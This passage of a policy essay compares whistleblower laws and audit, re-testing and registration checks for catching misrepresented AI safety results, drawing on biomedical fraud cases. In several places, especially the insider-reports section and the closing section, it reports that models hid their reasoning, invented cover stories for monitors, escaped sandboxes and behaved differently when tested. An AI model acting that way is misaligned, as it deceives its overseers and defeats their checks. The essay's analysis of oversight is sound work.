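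The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and outside parties too, as federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries do. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the risk that some would misuse the law against the companies, and that they had a fair interest in protecting trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, but it does not justify excluding contractors. SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a contractor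 who told the attorney general about a missing test run would not be publishing a trade secret.

Under the final law, a covered employee can report a present danger or a violation before anyone is harmed. The newspaper's criticism that the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, or if they predict a catastrophe, is therefore wrong, or at least overstated. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that list helps define whose job is covered, not what they may report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticises the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

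### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Developers will have to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended Act also goes beyond California's law on penalties, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary from the law firm Cooley. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general enforces the Act, and private individuals can't sue under it.

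New York did not write new whistleblower rules for AI because its existing labour law is broader than SB 53. New York's law protects employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. Workers must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. An insider reporting a lawful but dangerous AI project may therefore be better protected in New York than in San Francisco, where most of the largest developers are.

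The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in answer to a Commission request. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than one violation could cost in California. This rule protects the regulator from deception more directly than it protects readers of a system card.

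The AI Act also applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which member states implement through their own laws. It covers employees, former employees and contractors who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the company or directly to the authorities, and they can go to the press if the authorities do not act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. None of the American rules described here gives AI staff comparable protection for talking to journalists. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it does not protect reports of other dangers, and someone who works for an American company in California would probably struggle to use it.

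### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees of AI companies who tell a supervisor, a regulator or Congress about a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

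An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not resolved the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court and ask for a jury trial, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. This would help avoid delays like those in research misconduct cases, where researchers have waited years for decisions.

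OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, supports passing the bill but suggests ways to strengthen it. Both make a good case for the bill where a danger breaks no law. But SB 53 has an advantage when a safety result is false, because the federal bill would protect the person who reports the false statement without making the statement itself illegal. If omitting failures from a system card broke no federal law, the employee would have to show that the omission created a substantial and specific danger.

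In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. This gave the proposal its best chance, because Congress passes that bill every year. By 15 October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The AI protections are not known to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

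### Federal override of state laws

Congress could also weaken protection for insiders by overriding the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI rules in court. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. That September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

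Supporters of an override want one national rule instead of different rules in each state. Their complaint has some basis, because California and New York set different deadlines, although meeting the shorter one would usually satisfy both. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, and a coalition of other organisations asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states set stricter rules.

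The wording of a federal override matters a great deal for insiders because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress removed the ban on misleading statements without replacing it, employees would lose the clearest violation they can now report. California's general whistleblower law would survive, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and less conduct would be illegal. An override that included Grassley's protections and a federal ban on false safety statements would be better, especially for contractors.

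### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

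The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms partly as "police yourselves". It is only "morally binding", so a company that stopped its audits would break a public promise but not a law. SB 53 does not require large developers to hire outside assessors either, only to describe how they use them. The promise may still have an indirect legal effect, because a company could be sued for falsely claiming that independent auditors had checked its models.

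### Three employees who find the same omission

Suppose a developer in San Francisco reports in a system card that its new model gave no useful help in 200 tests on biological weapons. In fact, its staff ran 230 tests and left out 30 in which the model did help. In December 2026, three people find the full log: a safety researcher who designed the tests, a contractor who graded some of the answers, and an engineer who maintains the company's servers.

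| Who reports | To a manager or internal investigator | To the attorney general | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 | No specific protection |
| Contractor | Uncertain | Uncertain | No specific protection |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Protected by California's general law | Protected by California's general law | No specific protection |

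The safety researcher has the strongest position. She can use the anonymous channel, and she doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The company may avoid a penalty by arguing that a software fault spoiled the 30 runs and that leaving them out was reasonable, but she keeps her protection as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the card was misleading. She would be less safe if she had approved the card herself, because SB 53 does not give her immunity for her own part in the omission. She could then share the blame, as Karl-Henrik Grinnemo did in Sweden.

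The engineer's job does not include responsibility for safety risks, so SB 53's special protection does not cover him. California's general whistleblower law does, because it protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, and SB 53 makes the misleading statement a violation. SB 53 also expressly preserves this right for staff without its special protection. The engineer can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, but he has no right under SB 53 to use the anonymous internal channel. He would have much less legal protection if the card were accurate and he still thought the company should not release the model.

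The contractor's protection depends on his legal status. If a staffing agency placed him with the developer, he might argue that both are his employers. If he is genuinely self-employed, the developer could stop giving him work, and he would have little protection under either state law. If he worked in New York or the EU, New York's labour law or the EU directive would probably cover him.

None of the three has a right under SB 53 to tell an outside evaluator. METR's staff at Anthropic may be best able to understand the log, but they are not on the list of protected recipients. Anthropic has agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR for one investigation, and other developers could give similar permission, but that depends on the company. Adding approved evaluators to the list in SB 53 would let employees report to someone who could check the evidence quickly.

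Anthropic's staff gained another possible protection when the company went public in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting fraud, protects employees of public companies and some employees of their contractors if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The researcher would need to reasonably believe that the omission misled investors, which is plausible if the company's sales depend on its reputation for safety. Reporting fraud to the SEC can also lead to a reward, as a False Claims Act suit did for Joseph Thomas at Duke.

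### Why insiders talk to reporters

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to a reporter, a route that the American laws do not protect (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. Sources also claimed that some models hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

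OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Novara Media's *Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) described all the sources as employees, but some sources in the original story were from outside the two companies.

Anonymity explains part of the choice, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify, whereas even a strong legal case may take years and leave the employee without work. Also, most of the warnings were about what the companies should do next, not about a false statement or a broken rule, so an official who enforces the law may have seemed the wrong person to tell.

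Going public can also work faster. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the company's race to build powerful AI. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the Senate negotiations said his resignation was a large part of the reason for a new bipartisan safety bill. A confidential report to California's attorney general could not easily have had that effect. Hwang's and Macchiarini's accusers also needed publicity.

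But the November story is weak evidence that insiders avoid official channels, because it includes only people who spoke to a reporter. Some may have complained internally first, and the debates Mills describes suggest that colleagues and managers had heard similar concerns. Outsiders cannot count the people who went to the attorney general, because their reports are confidential. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about reports from covered employees each year from 2027, which should give a first indication of their number.

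An anonymous interview is also less useful than a report backed by records when a developer has misrepresented a safety result. Readers of the November story can't check the claim about invented cover stories, because they have no transcripts and don't know who made the claim. If an employee had given the attorney general the log of all 230 tests, an investigator could have compared it with the published card, and the state could then have demanded the original files.

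## Which mechanisms would catch which misrepresentation

In most of the cases so far, one check missed the problem and another found it. The table includes one dispute in which nobody proved fraud and one lawsuit that is still open.

| Case | What was false | Check that missed it | Who exposed it | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | Eleven cloned cell lines and their DNA matches | Journal referees | A former team member, reporters and young scientists | DNA tests of the cells | Almost 2 years from the first paper |
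| Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), naproxen | Rats' weights, blood tests and tumours | The FDA's reading of the report | FDA inspectors | The original animal records | 4 years from report to inspection |
| Duke, cancer drugs | Tumour data and labels | Outside reviewers Duke appointed | Two statisticians | Comparison with the original records | 4 years to end the trials, 9 to a federal finding |
| Duke, mouse lungs | Lung data used in grant applications | Supervision in the laboratory | Duke, after an embezzlement case, then an employee's lawsuit | A settlement without a ruling | 13 years from the first disputed grant |
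| Macchiarini | Patients' health after surgery | The university's head, who overruled an expert | Four doctors, then television | Medical records | Over 6 years |
| Han | Rabbit blood with added human antibodies | The team's own tests | Another laboratory | The samples and a confession | 2 years from discovery to sentence |
| Imanishi-Kari | Errors, but no proven fraud | The authors' reading of the draft | A junior colleague | An appeal hearing | 10 years |
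| OpenAI | Allegedly, assurances about containment and monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face, which alerted OpenAI | Nothing yet | 4 months from attack to lawsuit |
| Anthropic | The number of break-ins during tests | An AI agent's search | Anthropic's staff, while collecting files for METR | The missing transcripts | 6 weeks |

Examining original material (cells, weight sheets, tumour data, patients' files, rabbit blood and test transcripts) settled six of the nine cases. Once someone could examine it, serious problems often showed up quickly, within weeks in Hwang's case and half a day in IBT's. Most of the delay came before anyone with access looked, or afterwards, while institutions argued about blame. But access doesn't guarantee an answer, as the failed case against Imanishi-Kari shows.

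### How fraud usually comes to light

Famous scandals are a biased sample, because in each of them people eventually listened to an accuser. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) drew on a broader set of cases, starting with 2,171 lawsuits that investors brought against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept the large companies and removed weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had prompted its exposure. This is the study, published in 2010, that linked rewards to more employee reports in health care.

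Someone other than the company's management or board revealed the fraud in 152 of the cases, and no single group accounted for most of them. Employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13% and auditors about 10%. The SEC exposed only 7%.

Auditors had a reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those who exposed one lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out another way. METR faces a similar risk, since Anthropic can end its access. But auditors responded when their duties changed. After a new standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud, their share of the exposures rose from 6% to 24%. The economists found no sign that the new legal protection for employees had any effect. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their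 names, 82% alleged they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. The sample is small and everyone was more alert after the Enron scandal, but these results suggest that legal protection is not enough to get insiders to speak up.

Tips matter more in a larger collection of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* covers 2,402 frauds within organisations in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered a little under a quarter of the cases. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered. Many of the cases involved stealing from an employer, for example with false invoices, and employees may be more willing to report such theft than a false statement that benefits the company.

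Science follows a similar pattern. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* attributes most known cases to reports by colleagues or collaborators. According to *Survey* (Fisher, 2008), nearly 9% of 2,212 scientists surveyed for the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) said they had seen possible misconduct. *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) gives the researchers' estimate of at least 2,325 possible cases a year, of which 58% were reported. ORI was seeing about 24 cases a year at the time. Some of the possible cases may have been innocent, but that could hardly explain a hundredfold gap.

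In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment, since its former clients came under extra scrutiny that exposed frauds that had already begun. This is another reason not to read much into the absence of a proven fabrication at an AI developer.

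### What registration did for clinical trials

None of these routes works well if nobody outside the company knows a test took place. Drug companies used to be able to leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes a review of 74 antidepressant trials known to the FDA, of which 23 were unpublished. All 12 drugs looked better in the published trials than in the FDA's data. For one drug, nefazodone, the effect was 41% smaller in the FDA's data. The reviewers could measure the gap only because companies had to show their trials to the FDA.

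Registration makes such a list public. Before recruiting patients, researchers enter their plan in a database that records the date. The plan includes the treatment, the number of participants and the primary outcome, which is the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring registration before a trial started. Anyone can now look for registered trials whose results were never reported, or compare a paper with its original plan.

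The most striking evidence for registering trials comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large American heart trials. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published later were registered before publication, and only two showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not declared one beforehand.

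Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop. According to the paper's start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, so they cannot have registered there before they started. All of the later trials were registered and none of the early ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But they noted that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998.

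Researchers still depart from their registered plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies differed from the registered plan on a primary outcome. Some of these studies disclosed the change and had a good reason for it. But *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 19 of the 23 assessable discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. Other researchers register too late. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 92 of 559 published trials had registered only after they were complete.

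Enforcement is weak as well, and a register exposes broken promises only if someone checks it. In March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers that appeared not to have submitted required results (FDA, 2026). Its review found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that studies with registered plans reported positive results just as often as other studies, though they had larger samples.

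### Seven misrepresentations and six checks

The next table shows whether each kind of check would catch each of the seven ways a safety result can mislead. "Yes" means the check caught something similar in the named case or could readily have done so. The last column instead shows whether the law has punished such conduct or forced its disclosure, because penalties alone rarely uncover anything.

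| Misrepresentation | Advance review board | Raw-data audit | Independent re-testing | Advance registration | Insider report | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented run | No: Hwang | Yes: IBT | Partly: Hwang | No: Hwang | Yes: Hwang | Yes: Van Parijs |
| Altered scores | No: Duke cancer | Yes: Duke cancer | Yes: Duke cancer | Partly: drug trials | Partly: Duke cancer | Yes: IBT |
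| Omitted incidents | Partly: Hwang's eggs | Only with a full log: Anthropic | No: Anthropic | Partly: antidepressants | Yes: Macchiarini | Partly: IBT |
| Different model tested | No: Hwang | Partly: Hwang | Yes: Han | Partly: Llama 4 | Yes: Hwang | Yes: Han |
| Weak testing | Partly: IBT | No: IBT | Partly: bisphenol A | Partly: psychology | Partly: Duke cancer | No: Imanishi-Kari |
| Safeguard not operating | No: Hwang's donors | Partly: Able Laboratories | Yes: Mythos 5.1 | No: OpenAI | Yes: Illumina | Partly: Illumina |
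| Overstated conclusion | No: Duke cancer | Partly: METR | Partly: Duke cancer | Partly: heart trials | Partly: AI staff | No: GPT-5.3-Codex |

Boards that review research in advance are bad at catching misrepresentation because they act before there are any results. Hanyang University's board might have noticed the missing eggs, but it failed to protect the donors, and checking the DNA was not its job. A board that reviewed test methods could have objected to IBT's flawed plan for urine tests. Duke's ethics board commissioned a review of the science, but the reviewers relied on the researchers' own data.

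Raw-data audits are best at finding invented and altered results, such as IBT's blood tests and Duke's reversed patient outcomes. Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and judged that 73 contained false data. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the rate was 44% among the 153 trials for which the journal had data on individual patients, which implies a rate of about 2% (six trials) among the other 373. The journal may have been more likely to request the data when a trial looked suspicious, so access to the data may explain only part of the difference.

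An audit is less likely to catch a deception that happens before the measurement, such as Hwang's duplicate DNA samples. Auditors could detect the same trick at an AI developer if its logs identified the exact model. Able Laboratories passed several inspections while falsifying its records. Audited numbers also don't guarantee a sound conclusion, but reviewers with private evidence can dispute one, as METR did with Anthropic's view that its models had not crossed a warning threshold.

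Re-testing works well when the tester gets the real material. A second laboratory found human antibodies in Han's rabbit blood, and an outside evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 get around its sandbox. It works less well when a failure to replicate could have an innocent explanation, as when scientists who couldn't repeat Hwang's work blamed their own lack of skill. A better test may reveal what a weak one missed, as academic scientists argued about bisphenol A, but the two sides may dispute whose method is right. Re-testing is also unlikely to reproduce an omitted incident as rare as Anthropic's four break-ins.

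Advance registration would have shown that Meta's leaderboard entry was not the model people could download, if Meta had been required to name the exact version beforehand. It would not have exposed Hwang, who could have registered a plan to make eleven cell lines and then fabricated them. A registered test also does not show that a monitor still works months later.

Insiders can catch almost anything they know about, but someone has to act on their reports. Bradford Perez described the altered results and weak testing in his Duke laboratory, but the deans sent him back to the people responsible. Warnings about overstated conclusions, like those AI company staff gave a reporter in November 2026, are harder to act on because they often depend on judgement.

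Fabricating or altering results has led to legal penalties, and the threat of a subpoena made IBT list its studies. Illumina paid to settle claims about its cybersecurity without admitting them. The law does much less about weak tests or generous conclusions, which a company can defend as honest error or a difference of opinion. OpenAI used the difference-of-opinion defense when critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards.

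### How many people know

Suppose *m* people know about a false result and each has the same chance *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

| Chance that each person reports | 5 people know | 20 people know | 50 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
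| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A deception that many people know about is hard to keep secret, even if each of them is unlikely to speak. The formula can also estimate each person's chance of speaking from the chance that anyone does. If three scientists witnessed each incident in the ORI survey, a 58% chance that someone reported it would mean each had about a 25% chance of reporting it. The number three is only an illustration, and employees of an AI developer might behave quite differently.

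People often don't decide independently whether to speak. OpenAI's departing staff all faced the same agreement not to criticise the company, so the same fear could silence all of them. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody dares to speak, and at the other half each person has a 10% chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 5%, but with 20 people who know, the chance of a report falls from 64% to 44%, and it can never exceed 50% however many people know.

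Each person may also assume that someone else will report, in which case *p* falls as *m* grows. Some of those who know may have taken part and fear blame. But one report can encourage others. After Young June Ryu approached the television producers, other witnesses and then young scientists online added their own evidence.

A company can also keep *m* small. Hwang gave few people access to his human cells, and a developer could restrict the full test log to a few staff. If a model invents the data and nobody notices, *m* is zero and whistleblower protections won't help.

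### What a random audit can find

An auditor doesn't have to wait for an insider. Suppose a developer reports 400 test results, eight of which are wrong, and an auditor compares 40 of them, chosen at random, with the raw data. The chance that the first wrong result is outside the sample is 360/400. If it is, the chance that the second is outside too is 359/399, and so on:

(360/400) × (359/399) × ... × (353/393) ≈ 0.43

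The auditor therefore has about a 57% chance of drawing at least one wrong result. Reaching 95% would require checking 124 results. If only one of the 400 is wrong, a sample of 40 has a 10% chance of including it, and that one result could be the most dangerous. So the auditor should check every result that the release decision depends on, and sample the rest.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises any wrong result they see. If the auditor spots each one only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the eight drops to about 34%. Someone who swaps the model before the test could reduce that chance much further.

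Suppose all 400 published results are accurate, but the developer left out another 20 in which the model behaved badly. The auditor could check all 400 and find nothing wrong. With a complete log of all 420 tests, the auditor could see that 20 were missing from the published results just by counting the entries. This is why it matters that California demanded a full list of OpenAI's incidents rather than a few examples.

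A test log that the company compiles afterwards may be incomplete even when the company is honest, as Anthropic's first search showed. If outsiders received a list of the tests before anyone knew the results, a developer would find it much harder to hide those with embarrassing results.

### A register of AI safety tests

No frontier developer is known to register its safety tests publicly before running them. The nearest proposal comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want researchers to submit a "claim inventory" with any paper on frontier AI safety, listing each safety claim, how far it applies, the evidence needed to check it and who may see that evidence. This would help reviewers, but researchers would write the inventory when they submit the paper, after they know the results.

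A register could work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer files an entry with an independent body that records the date. The entry identifies the exact model and its safeguards, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the grader and the score that would cause concern.
2. The developer keeps dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons, in a sealed file. It gives the register the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. An auditor can later open the file and confirm that it is the original.
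3. If staff change the test, they file a dated amendment with the reason. They can still explore freely, but have to label those results as exploratory.
4. After testing, the developer reports a result for every entry or explains why there is none. A failed run stays on the list.
5. Someone outside the testing team compares the system card with the register before release.

The last step matters because checking has to be somebody's job. Voluntary checking has worked poorly in medicine. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and sent the editors 58 letters about unreported changes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* notes that, in another experiment, giving peer reviewers the registration details did not reduce the discrepancies.

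A developer could cheat by testing a model in secret and registering only the tests it expected to pass. An auditor could look for this by comparing the register with the company's records of computer use, and an employee who knew of an unregistered run would have something specific to report. But a register of tests would not cover unplanned incidents, such as an agent escaping during training. Those need a separate log that staff cannot edit.

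### Where the comparison with biomedicine is weak

The most obvious difference is speed. Federal investigators took five years after Duke ended its trials to announce a finding, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within three months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those change, with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents. It would also help to decide whether a result is reliable without waiting to settle who is to blame, as Coombes urged after the Duke trials. Checking reliability may take only days if the logs exist. Slow investigations would still be useful, because the same staff, tests and graders may produce the next model's results.

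Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI than in most biology, because some of the evidence could help an attacker or a competitor. But the FDA has long inspected confidential records, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. Confidential review works if the reviewers are trustworthy and can publish their conclusions, although other scientists still can't check their judgement.

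Universities also fear losing grants, whereas frontier developers pay for their own research. Governments could still apply pressure by refusing to buy a model without an audited safety report, much as the FDA can refuse a bad study. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into government purchasing, especially for health and defence, and requiring developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Both ideas are sensible, but neither would stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally or selling it to private customers. Stopping that would take a regulator with powers like the FDA's.

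Registering AI tests in advance is more useful while testing methods are unsettled, although some object that there is little point in auditing such tests. Medicine has long had a similar problem. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding with and without the treatment, ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. Someone who could choose the definition afterwards could have reported either result. AI testers have similar freedom over prompts, graders and the number of attempts unless they register those choices first. Registration can't show that the chosen test was a good one, so outsiders also need to run their own tests.

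The comparison is weakest where a model may behave differently when tested, because a rat's tumours are the same whether or not an inspector is watching. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research in which models gave deceptive answers that fooled every monitor that judged the models by their output.

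Developers can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and comparing the results with logs of the model's actual use. They can also report how often a model appears to suspect it is being tested. If a developer knows that this happens often and leaves it out of the system card, an employee or an auditor with the transcripts could expose the omission. But if the model conceals its suspicion and nobody at the company notices, all the records will be accurate, and none of biomedicine's checks would reveal the problem.
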